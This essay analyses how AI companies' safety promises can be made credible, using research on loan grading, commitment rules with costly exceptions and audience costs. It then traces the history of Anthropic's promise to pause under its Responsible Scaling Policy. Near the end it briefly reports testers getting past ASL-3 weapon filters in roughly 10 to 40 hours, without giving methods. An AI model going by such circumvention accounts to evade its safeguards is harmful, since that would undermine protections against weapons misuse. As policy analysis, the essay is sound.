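The bank's remedy then misses some of the borrowers who need it most, because the lenders with the most to lose from a review have the strongest reason to avoid downgrading a borrower. The remedy can also look more effective than it is, because when the bank checks how well its lenders handle grade 4 borrowers, it sees only those someone was willing to downgrade.

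McNamara and colleagues studied one bank, but people distort classifications elsewhere too. Police forces have recorded offences as less serious to make crime look lower. Banks' internal grades for large shared loans in the United States became too favourable by about 7% of a grade a year, and the drift was stronger where a downgrade would have forced the bank to set aside more money.

An AI company creates the same incentive if it can sell a model just below its trigger but must wait months to sell one just above it. Harsher consequences strengthen the incentive, so a stricter promise can lead to a less honest assessment. Anthropic made this argument as part of its case for rewriting its policy. Banks eventually discover a bad loan because the borrower stops paying. But an AI company may never learn that it wrongly cleared a model that could help someone make a weapon, because years may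 pass before anybody tries.

### Reviews that come whatever the grade

Another bank partly avoided the problem. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina that recommended moving each business client to a different loan officer after three years. Officers graded their clients every month from 1, the safest, to 5. The paper compared those grades with the ones other banks gave the same firms.

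Over an officer's first two years with a client, the grades the officer gave became more favourable and less informative. At the end of the second year, firms on grade 2 were no more likely to default than firms on grade 1, after the researchers adjusted for other banks' grades. At the end of the third year, when officers expected a handover, the difference was 28 percentage points. The same improvement appeared when the officer ended up keeping the client, so expecting a handover was enough. Grades that a computer calculated from firms' accounts and payment history did not show this pattern.

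The officers had good reason to hide bad news. One who downgraded a client in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms. But if the officer said nothing and a successor exposed the problem, the damage was two to four times as large. Successors could report problems freely, because a downgrade in their first six months did not hurt their careers.

These figures give a rough idea of how likely exposure has to be before admitting a problem is the better career choice. If exposure would harm an officer's career twice as much as admitting the problem, an officer who cares only about their career should admit it once the chance of exposure passes 50%. If exposure would do four times as much harm, the threshold is 25%. When no successor is due, the chance of exposure may be well below 25%.

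The important difference is that the bank McNamara and colleagues studied brought in a new person based on the lender's own grade, while the bank in Argentina mostly did so on a fixed schedule. A lender at the first bank could therefore keep the newcomer away by grading leniently, but an officer in Argentina could not change the schedule that way. The bank in Argentina also lent more towards the end of the third year, so getting more bad news did not simply make it more cautious.

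This evidence comes from only one bank, and the improvement was temporary. The threat of rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of loan officers, whose reputations were probably secure already. It might not affect senior people at an AI company either.

### What a company could take from this

The evidence supports some design choices much better than others, and none of it comes from AI companies.

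| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Fix a stopping condition in advance | Several experiments, though limits can also make people quit too early |
| Have someone other than the project's leaders write it | One study, with senior executives |
| Give the later decision to someone new | Several studies in laboratories and companies, with one mixed replication |
| Choose someone who did not share the original optimism | Several studies of why people persist, but little direct testing |
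| Keep heavy costs away from a classification that the affected people make themselves | One direct study of a bank, with related evidence from other lenders |
| Hold reviews on fixed dates | One bank |
| Judge people on their method | One successful experiment, which later researchers could not repeat |

For a safety framework, the most practical of these is probably the fixed date. A company could have outsiders reassess its models every six months, including those its own staff had judged to be well below the threshold. Staff would then know that someone with no stake in the earlier answer would look at the same evidence. The outsiders would need access to the raw results, since a summary by the original team could be shaped by its earlier judgement.

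A company can make it easier to admit that a model may be dangerous by building safeguards before the test results come in, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

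## When is a promise credible if it allows exceptions?

A fixed review date determines when a company must look at its evidence again, but not what penalty it should face if it then wants to drop a promise. The penalty has to be large enough to stop the company from giving in to commercial pressure, but small enough to let it correct a mistake. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for governments and central banks, and many favour a rule that can be broken if the rule-breaker accepts a penalty. Political scientists have tried to measure the size of the penalty when it consists only of public disapproval.

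### Why the best plan stops looking best

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can end up with a bad result by doing the best thing available at every step. Its simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If the government announced that it would never pay for dams and levees there, and people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But people can work out that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money and a sensible government will do it, so they build there and the government pays for the dams and levees.

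This is time inconsistency, which occurs when a plan that is best today no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would get fewer new drugs.

The problem arises because a policy affects people before it takes effect, through what they expect. By the time the government acts, those people have already made their decisions, so it no longer counts its influence on them. Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation, using a simple relationship in which λ is a positive number:

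*unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)*

If people expect stable prices, the government can reduce unemployment by causing some inflation. But people know this, so they come to expect inflation, and the government then has to cause as much as they expect just to stop unemployment from rising. The country ends up with more inflation than under a strict rule of stable prices, and no less unemployment.

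Kydland and Prescott assumed that the government takes the whole future into account, knows what its actions will do, and never changes its aims. The government still drops its plan without having learned anything, so time inconsistency is different from a change of mind.

An AI company that promises to hold back a dangerous model is in a similar position. It gets much of the benefit early, when researchers join because they believe the promise and governments see less need to regulate. Once the model is ready, the company already has those benefits and would lose by waiting. Even executives who made the promise sincerely may then think it best to release the model. If researchers and governments expect this, they won't believe the promise in the first place.

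### Tying one's own hands

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can make a promise believable. They can arrange to lose a lot if they break it, or make it impossible to break.

One of his examples is a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. Unless the seller has a better offer, he can get at most $16,000.

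The bet works because the seller can see it and the buyer can't cancel it. But it can also hurt the buyer, because it has no exception for a rival bidder. If someone else offers $18,000, the buyer loses a house he would have bought for $19,000.

Schelling noticed that a public statement can serve the same purpose as such a bet. A union leader who has told members they will get a certain wage can't easily settle for less, and the employer knows it. An AI company that publishes a safety promise also stakes its reputation, but nobody has fixed how much it would lose by breaking the promise.

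A company could try to avoid the buyer's trouble by writing the exceptions into its promise. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for this, since a rule can prescribe different actions in different circumstances as long as people can observe which circumstances hold. But outsiders often can't. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, explain that the dilemma arises only when the decision maker is biased and has private information. Without the bias, one could let them decide, and without the private information, one could write down the right action for every case. An AI company under commercial pressure, with test results that only its own staff fully understand, has both problems.

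### Rules that may be broken at a cost

Susanne Lohmann's "Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy" (1992) is the classic model of a rule with an exception that carries a penalty. A government that knows it will be tempted to cause inflation hands control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low in normal times, but the banker will do too little to help the economy in a severe crisis. So the government keeps the power to overrule the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does.

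Overruling the banker would do the government more harm than good except in a severe crisis, so in normal times it leaves the banker alone. The banker knows this and, in a crisis, gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. The exception changes what the banker does even though the government never has to use it. Using it has to do the government some harm, or the government would step in whenever it was tempted, but the harm has to be small enough that the threat is real in a crisis.

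Lohmann's fixed cost distinguishes cases only by how much is at stake. That works well if more is usually at stake when the reason for breaking a rule is good, as may be true when the reason is a deep recession. It works less well for an AI company, which could easily gain more from breaking a rule to release a profitable model than from breaking one to remove a useless filter.

In practice, the political penalty for overriding a commitment depends on how people react. Lohmann argued in a later article that the penalty for overriding a monetary institution is neither zero nor infinite, though some economists treat it as one or the other. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, but with others "nobody cares enough to make a fuss".

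Harsher penalties for breaking promises can also lead people to promise less. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that a key reason governments avoid strong commitments is the harm they would suffer from breaking them. If critics punished AI companies heavily for every broken promise, some companies would behave better, but others would publish vaguer promises.

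Expecting an exception to be used can also make its use more likely. If currency traders expect a government to use its right to devalue, they demand higher interest rates, which makes defending the currency more painful and devaluing more attractive. The same could happen among AI companies, because a company that expects its rivals to use their exceptions has more reason to use its own.

### A worked example

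Suppose an AI company has promised to keep a certain filter on its models. Sometimes the filter works as intended, but the company could earn more by removing it. The extra earnings are worth up to 40 to the company, in whatever unit it uses to weigh its interests. At other times the promise has turned out to be a mistake, as with the filter that mostly blocked vaccine researchers, and keeping the promise leaves the company between 20 and 100 worse off.

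If breaking the promise always costs 50, the company never breaks it for commercial gain, because that gain is at most 40. But the company also keeps every mistaken rule that costs it less than 50. If the costs of mistaken rules were spread evenly between 20 and 100, the company would keep three in eight of them.

Changing the amount doesn't solve this. A charge just above 40 would still keep the company from giving in to any temptation, but the company would also keep a quarter of its mistaken rules. A charge just below 20 would let it drop every mistaken rule, but also give in to any temptation worth more than the charge. No single charge can separate the two kinds of case, because a case worth 30 could be either.

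Now suppose an independent reviewer examines the company's reasons. The company pays 10 if the reviewer accepts them and 50 if not. Reviewers make mistakes, so let *a* be the chance that the reviewer accepts a bad case, in which the company only wants the money, and let *r* be the chance that the reviewer rejects a good case, in which the rule is mistaken.

In a bad case, the company pays 10 with probability *a* and 50 otherwise. On average, it pays:

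*10a + 50(1 − a) = 50 − 40a*

This has to be more than 40 to stop the strongest temptation. So 40*a* must be less than 10, and *a* must be less than one quarter.

In a good case, the company pays 50 with probability *r* and 10 otherwise, which averages:

*10(1 − r) + 50r = 10 + 40r*

The company will drop even the least burdensome mistaken rule only if this is less than 20. That means 40*r* must be less than 10, so *r* must be less than one quarter.

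| Case | Value to the company of breaking the promise | Flat charge of 50 | Reviewer wrong one time in five | Reviewer wrong one time in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest temptation | 40 | Keeps promise | Average charge 42, keeps promise | Average charge 37, breaks promise |
| Cheapest mistaken rule | 20 | Keeps mistaken rule | Average charge 18, drops it | Average charge 23, keeps it |
| Moderately costly mistaken rule | 45 | Keeps mistaken rule | Average charge 18, drops it | Average charge 23, drops it |

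The limits move if the charges change. With a low charge *L*, a high charge *H*, a strongest temptation *T* and a cheapest mistake *M*, they are:

*a < (H − T) / (H − L)* and *r < (M − L) / (H − L)*

Raising the high charge from 50 to 90 would allow the reviewer to pass up to five-eighths of bad cases, because the threat of rejection would be a stronger deterrent. But if the reviewer wrongly rejected more than one good case in eight, the company would start to keep mistaken rules out of fear. A harsher penalty therefore requires a reviewer who is better at recognising good reasons.

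The calculation assumes the company cares only about its average cost. A company that especially wanted to avoid the charge of 50 would keep some mistaken rules even if the reviewer were fairly accurate.

It also assumes that the company knows which kind of case it has. Executives who have persuaded themselves that a bad case is a good one will expect the charge for a good one. If the reviewer is wrong one time in five, they will expect a charge of 18 and break the promise for any temptation worth more than that. The research on bolstering suggests that this could happen often. For such a company, a reviewer who could block the change would be safer than one who could only raise the charge for it.

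The deterrent also depends on the order of events. In the example, the company breaks its promise before it learns what it has to pay. If it could ask the reviewer first and drop the idea after a refusal, it would lose nothing by asking and would ask whenever it was tempted. A reviewer who was wrong one time in five would then let through a fifth of the bad cases. Charging the company 10 for every refused request would restore the deterrent, as long as the reviewer wrongly accepted no more than a quarter of the bad cases, the same limit as before.

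Finally, the company mustn't be able to shop around for a reviewer who agrees with it. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept one bad case in five, and their mistakes are independent. If the company could consult both and use whichever answer it preferred, its chance of getting a bad case through would rise from 20% to 36%, which is over the limit. The company could get the same result less visibly if it paid the reviewer or chose the next one.

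### Who should have to ask?

Reviews take money and time, so a company can't send every decision to an outsider. Halac and Yared worked out when a check is worth its cost. In their model, someone sets a spending rule for a manager who knows more about what the project needs but always wants to spend more than is best. An audit reveals what the project really needs.

If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. A manager may spend up to the limit without asking, and a manager who needs considerably more can request an audit and then receive the right amount. Auditing every manager is never best, however cheap audits are. Auditing the large requests also restrains managers with smaller needs, because they can't pass a small need off as a large one.

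When audits cost more, auditing only the middle-sized requests can be better. But headquarters must then approve spending that it knows is too high, so that managers will agree to an audit. Few organisations could keep that commitment once they had seen the audit results. Halac and Yared found that if headquarters can't bind itself to do so, the limit with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worth having.

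Many organisations already use such rules. Salespeople can often give discounts up to a set percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Germany's limit on government borrowing once allowed exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost anything. Since 2010 the exception has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament has to approve each use and a plan to repay the extra borrowing.

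An AI company could copy both parts of the German design by naming events that outsiders can check and publishing a plan for returning to the old standard. Outsiders can verify a flood much more easily than the condition in Anthropic's old escape clause, which depended on what a competitor had built and how well it was protected.

Halac and Yared's main model assumes that audits are always correct. This is reasonable when checking an invoice, but not when judging whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. Their results support the general form of the rule, and the worked example suggests how accurate the reviewer would need to be.

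### What a leader loses by backing down

Both the flat charge and the reviewer's charge work only if someone can enforce them. When no court or contract does, the main penalty for the company is how other people react. The closest research is on audience costs, the support or trust that someone loses by publicly backing down.

The political scientist James Fearon developed the theory in 1994 to explain why countries sometimes believe each other's threats. A president who publicly threatens to use force and then does nothing may lose popularity or even office. If the other country knows this, it has more reason to take the threat seriously. This penalty is hard to measure from historical records, because leaders who expect a large one avoid making threats they might have to abandon.

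Michael Tomz therefore used survey experiments, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to send troops but didn't send them. The invasion and the American inaction were the same in both stories, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat.

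*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which built on Tomz's design, found that breaking the threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points, and that 72% of respondents gave the president's inconsistency as the reason for their disapproval. Tomz found that the penalty was larger when the president had gone further before backing down.

In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether giving a reason would help a president who backed down from a threat to intervene. Some respondents read that the president had received new information suggesting that intervention was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval of this president was 39%, compared with 33% for one who had stayed out from the start. The difference could be due to chance, but this president did not suffer the usual loss of approval for backing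 down.

Levy and colleagues repeated this with 2,226 people recruited online in 2014. They also tested the opposite reversal, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force | Stayed out after new information | 65% |
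| Threatened force | Went in | 53% |
| Would stay out | Went in | 41% |
| Would stay out | Went in after new information | 51% |

Backing down without a reason lowered a president's popularity by 22 points. But a president who backed down after receiving new information was 14 points more popular than one who had never made the threat. Perhaps respondents thought this president was firm at first and then sensible. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty, and intelligence reduced it slightly more.

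This is encouraging for a company that wants to correct a mistaken rule, because people don't seem to demand consistency for its own sake. But a promise is much weaker if its maker can escape the penalty by mentioning new information. The survey told respondents that the information was real, whereas the public would have to take someone's word for it.

Even a weaker excuse seems to help. *Is There a Trump Effect* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the penalty for backing down by saying it was "in America's interest". Democrats accepted this from Trump, although they doubted his credibility. In the worked example, such a public would be like a reviewer who accepts almost every excuse. If the reviewer accepted nine bad cases in ten, the average penalty for a bad case would fall to 14, far too little to deter a temptation worth 40.

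The results for joining a war are more relevant to AI companies because most of their safety promises are promises to hold back. A company that promises not to release a model and then releases it looks more like a president who promised to stay out of a war and then went in. The penalty for that reversal was only 12 points, and *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a replication from the summer of 2021, found no penalty for it, though it did replicate the penalty for abandoning a threat.

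Levy and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. The threat named the event that would bring a response, so respondents could easily tell that the president had broken it, whereas they may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". If this is right, a company would suffer more for breaking a promise with a precise trigger than for dropping a general assurance of caution. Levy and colleagues left this for a later study, and it would be easy to test with companies' promises.

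### Do these costs exist outside surveys?

Historians and political scientists who have studied real crises are much more doubtful. In his original article, Fearon used John F. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a leader raising the penalty for backing down. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) describes historical research suggesting that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to Kennedy's position at home. This matters because a penalty can make a threat more believable only if the other side notices it.

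Takei and colleagues tested whether people notice. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country objected to an American military base. Some read that its leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader had made no threat. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. Before they learned the outcome, respondents who read about the threat were also more likely to expect an attack, by about 22 points if the country was a democracy and 24 if it was a dictatorship.

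So ordinary people can work out that a leader will suffer for making an empty threat. That doesn't show that Khrushchev worked it out, or that any head of government gives it much weight in a crisis, when they have much else to think about.

Critics have also questioned what the surveys measure. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment that told some respondents whether the president's military advisers expected an intervention to succeed. Without this information, people who read about an abandoned threat may conclude that the president misjudged the situation. When respondents believed that intervention would probably work, they thought less of a president who had stayed out from the beginning, so backing down looked less bad by comparison. Part of the penalty in the usual experiments may therefore be for apparent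 incompetence.

The audience's original preferences also matter. Researchers who reviewed past crises found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Similarly, Casler and Clark's *Trade Rage* found in a survey that people disliked the president's threat to impose tariffs and generally supported backing down.

A real penalty may still be too small to stop a leader from backing down. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz measured what leaders lose by backing down without comparing it with what they would lose by going to war. A leader who expects to lose 16 points for backing down from a threat and 30 for an unpopular war will still back down.

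The historical cases are a skewed sample, since in most of them the leader expected little punishment. The surveys avoid this problem, but they measure only people's immediate reactions to an invented president. It seems reasonable to conclude that people dislike broken commitments, but that their dislike is often too weak, or too easy to talk them out of, to determine what a leader does.

### Trust after a broken promise

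Approval surveys measure how people react on a single day. A company has to keep dealing with the people it has let down, so it also matters whether those people come to trust it again.

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied this with 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passed it, the $6 grew to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted every partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

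Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, participants received an apology, a promise that the partner would always return $9, both, or no message. The researchers then compared how many people in each group passed their money.

Steady good behaviour restored trust when the partner had been selfish without lying, but lying did lasting damage. By the sixth round, after three rounds of fair treatment, people who had received the false promises were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money than people who had received no messages. The gap was projected to settle at about 37 points if the game continued, although this projection was based on only a few rounds.

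A new promise raised the share of people who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points if there had been no lie, but by only about 7 points after a lie. Even without a lie, the promise made little difference by the sixth round, because by then people had seen the partner behave well. The apology on its own had no clear effect.

False promises worked for a while. In the second round, people who had received them were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money, even though their partner had already broken the first promise. A company that cares only about the next few months might therefore gain from a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

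The most useful finding for companies is that breaking a promise can do more damage than behaving just as badly without having made one. A company that isn't sure it would pause should be wary of promising to. But the experiment doesn't cover a company that promised sincerely and then changed its mind for a good reason. The partner in the game could have kept both promises, but broke them for money and gave no explanation.

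How a company explains a broken promise may affect how much people trust it afterward. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Peter Kim and others, in which people watched a job interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology led to more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but to less when it was dishonesty. A company that has broken a promise therefore has a reason to present the breach as an honest mistake about the science, whether or not it was one.

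Penalties can also make it harder to build trust. In research by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, people who had used a binding contract credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour. Someone who watches a company keep a promise under threat of a heavy fine learns little about what it would do without the fine. This effect on trust is a poor reason to avoid fines, but it does mean that outsiders shouldn't relax them just because the company has behaved well under them.

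### From voters to a company's audiences

*Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) argues that a leader's public statements create audience costs only if citizens can punish the leader and can learn, for example from the press or the opposition, whether a policy was any good. A company's staff, customers, investors and regulators meet these conditions to very different degrees.

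Staff are probably the best informed about a company's reasons for making an exception. When the company cites new evidence for weakening a safeguard, the people who ran the tests know whether that evidence exists. They can object or leave, and either would hurt a company that competes for a small number of researchers. But many of them also own shares, which gives them a financial reason not to object, and anyone who leaves loses influence over the next decision.

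Customers can switch developers more easily than citizens can replace a president, but they may not do so over a broken safety promise. A firm that buys a model to write software loses nothing obvious when the developer weakens a biological weapons filter, because the danger falls mostly on other people. But the firm loses the use of the model if the developer keeps its word and withdraws it. Like the public in the tariff survey, customers may prefer the company to back down.

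Investors will probably feel the same way, unless they expect the broken promise to lead to lawsuits, regulation or an expensive accident. Regulators have the clearest reason to care about people outside the company, and they can set a known penalty for a breach instead of relying on general outrage. They may also be able to demand the evidence behind an exception, which would make it harder for a company to invent one.

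The sizes of the effects in the surveys can't be applied to companies. Nobody knows how to convert 22 points of presidential approval into resignations or lost sales, and citizens may care about their country's honour in a way that customers don't care about a supplier's. But for a company's promise to be credible, the company must still expect to lose more than it would gain by breaking it, and the people relying on the promise must believe that this is so.

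Companies can also hide a reversal more easily than the president in these surveys could. Every respondent learned about the broken threat because it was in the story. A company can change one sentence in a long policy, or quietly stop running a test, and people may not notice. If they notice half the time, a penalty of 50 averages only 25. To outweigh a temptation of 40, the penalty would have to be more than 80.

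## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safety work fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before ever having to act on it. The company published each version of the policy, and the employee who led the rewrite explained his reasons at length, so outsiders can check more easily than with most reversals whether the company changed its mind for good reasons or gave in to pressure.

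### The promise in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching. If a test gave a warning and the protections were not ready, the company would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

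Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. Existing customers would keep the models that had already passed safety tests. Anthropic expected the requirements for level 3 to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two.

The company had already considered the problem of less careful competitors. It said in a footnote that it would not count other companies' language models when working out how much danger its own models added. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that just because other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

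The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", which would not have covered a commercial rival with weak filters. Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe. If AI could help with defence, the company might then loosen its restrictions considerably. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

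Anthropic also emphasised the promise to outsiders. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said the company was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

The board could change any of this, but Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. So readers had little reason to expect it to drop the promise to pause.

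### A wider exception in 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still included the promise to pause training if the model's weights were not secure enough, but dropped the promise to plan the company's finances around a pause. Instead, Anthropic would "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses".

Version 2.0 also introduced the escape clause that was still in the policy in 2025. The clause let Anthropic lower its requirements if a less careful developer posed a serious risk, a condition that an ordinary competitor could meet. This reversed the reasoning of the 2023 footnote, because other companies' dangerous models could now justify more risk from Anthropic's own.

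Anthropic published a change log with version 2.0 listing what it considered the most notable changes. The log does not include two changes that made a pause less likely: the wider exception and the removal of the promise about finances.

Anthropic kept the pause wording in version 2.1, in March 2025, but dropped a related promise to define each new safety level before its models reached the one below. This was meant to ensure there was always another stopping point ahead. Anthropic said publicly that the promise added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It added new thresholds in the same update.

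### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger protections for more dangerous models, including security against well-resourced state hackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

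Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

| Version | Promise about pausing or delay | When Anthropic could depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
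| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Pause training if security is inadequate, and withdraw a model if other measures can't make it safe enough | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent protections, which poses a serious risk to the world |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on competitors | Outside those two situations, there is no promise to delay |

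One of the two remaining promises to delay applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. The other applies when every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic would then match their precautions and hold back its own models until it could do so.

Both promises require good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic may rarely have. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it is very hard to know what precautions competitors take, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He describes this part of the policy as a signal of the company's intentions more than a solution to the race between developers.

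### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argued that a company that paused alone would lose influence to less careful ones. It also said that in 2023 it had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, the danger would be obvious and governments would help provide protections that no company could manage alone. Instead, politicians came to care more about competitiveness, and test results were too ambiguous to help much in persuading them. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

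Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He expresses no regret about the rewrite and thinks the old policy was badly designed. He says he never expected such policies to make one company pause while others continued. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that could later become law, and to create more agreement about the risks.

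Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He gives the example of biology, where Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, despite a well-funded trial. He had once imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince governments. He now expects a long period in which a pause would convince almost nobody. He thinks pausing then would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

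Karnofsky also thought the next set of safeguards was out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He argues that the company would have had to pause, possibly for years, to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then, or restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff who planned for this could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time.

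Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise until Anthropic needed the escape clause, but thought that two conflicting plans would confuse staff about what to work on. He also feared that a last-minute exception would teach other companies to drop their own promises once those became inconvenient. He accepts that pausing unilaterally might be right in some future situation, and has a private document about when that would be, but he doubts anyone could write a reliable rule for it in advance.

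The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade governments. It is a weaker reason not to pause, because a model can be dangerous before anyone can prove it. Under its old policy, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous unless the company could make the case that it was safe. To drop that rule, one has to believe that pausing alone would do little good even if the danger were real.

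### What the report of pressure proves

Karnofsky also describes from the inside the incentive to misjudge a model. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

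His account is worth taking seriously because the policy was his main job and he was describing something unflattering about his employer. But he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and the pressure was one of his main arguments for it. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He does not name a model, test or meeting that outsiders could check.

People plausibly felt this pressure, because one answer had such serious consequences under the old policy. But his account gives no example of the pressure changing an answer, and his assurance that the calls were reasonable doesn't rule it out. A bank lender who keeps giving a struggling borrower slightly generous grades can defend each one, and a safety team that keeps finding its models just below a threshold may be able to do the same. One way to check would be to give outsiders the same test results without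 telling them what Anthropic had concluded. If their judgements near the thresholds were consistently less favourable than Anthropic's, that would suggest a bias.

Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky has reservations about outside review because reviewers would see very sensitive information, and the company would have little recourse if they criticised it unfairly. He also notes that many potential reviewers have friends at Anthropic or might receive donations from its employees. These practical difficulties make it hard to find a good judge, but they don't show that the pause itself was a mistake.

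### What the old policy achieved

The best evidence in favour of the old policy is the work on ASL-3. To stop its models from helping people with weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritised this work largely because the policy required it.

Besides building the classifiers, engineers had to fit them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints that the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models applied the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without the public goal, only some teams would have done their part and the protection would have been weak.

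Having to report on the safeguards in writing made people more careful about changing them, but still let them make changes they could justify. When someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The results on security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large file of model weights. But Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by sophisticated employees. Anthropic excluded such employees in May 2025, the same month it switched the protections on.

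Outsiders have questioned how much the filters achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in his reply to Karnofsky that people could get around most models' protections with about ten hours of effort. But his example was a test involving a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover at the time. Someone involved in that test reported in the same discussion that the team later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work. Anthropic then fixed the weakness. The filters therefore made misuse harder but not impossible, and nobody has shown how many attackers the extra effort would deter.

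Karnofsky is not sure that all this was worth the effort, but he thinks it shows that a public goal can get a company to do safety work it would otherwise neglect. That seems right, but this case gives less support to his further claim that a goal can work nearly as well without the threat of a pause. The ASL-3 protections were a requirement as well as a goal, so Anthropic could not release a model that needed them until they were ready. He believes that most of the motivation came from embarrassment and annoyed managers. But Anthropic risked both embarrassment and delay, so the case can't show how well either would have worked alone.

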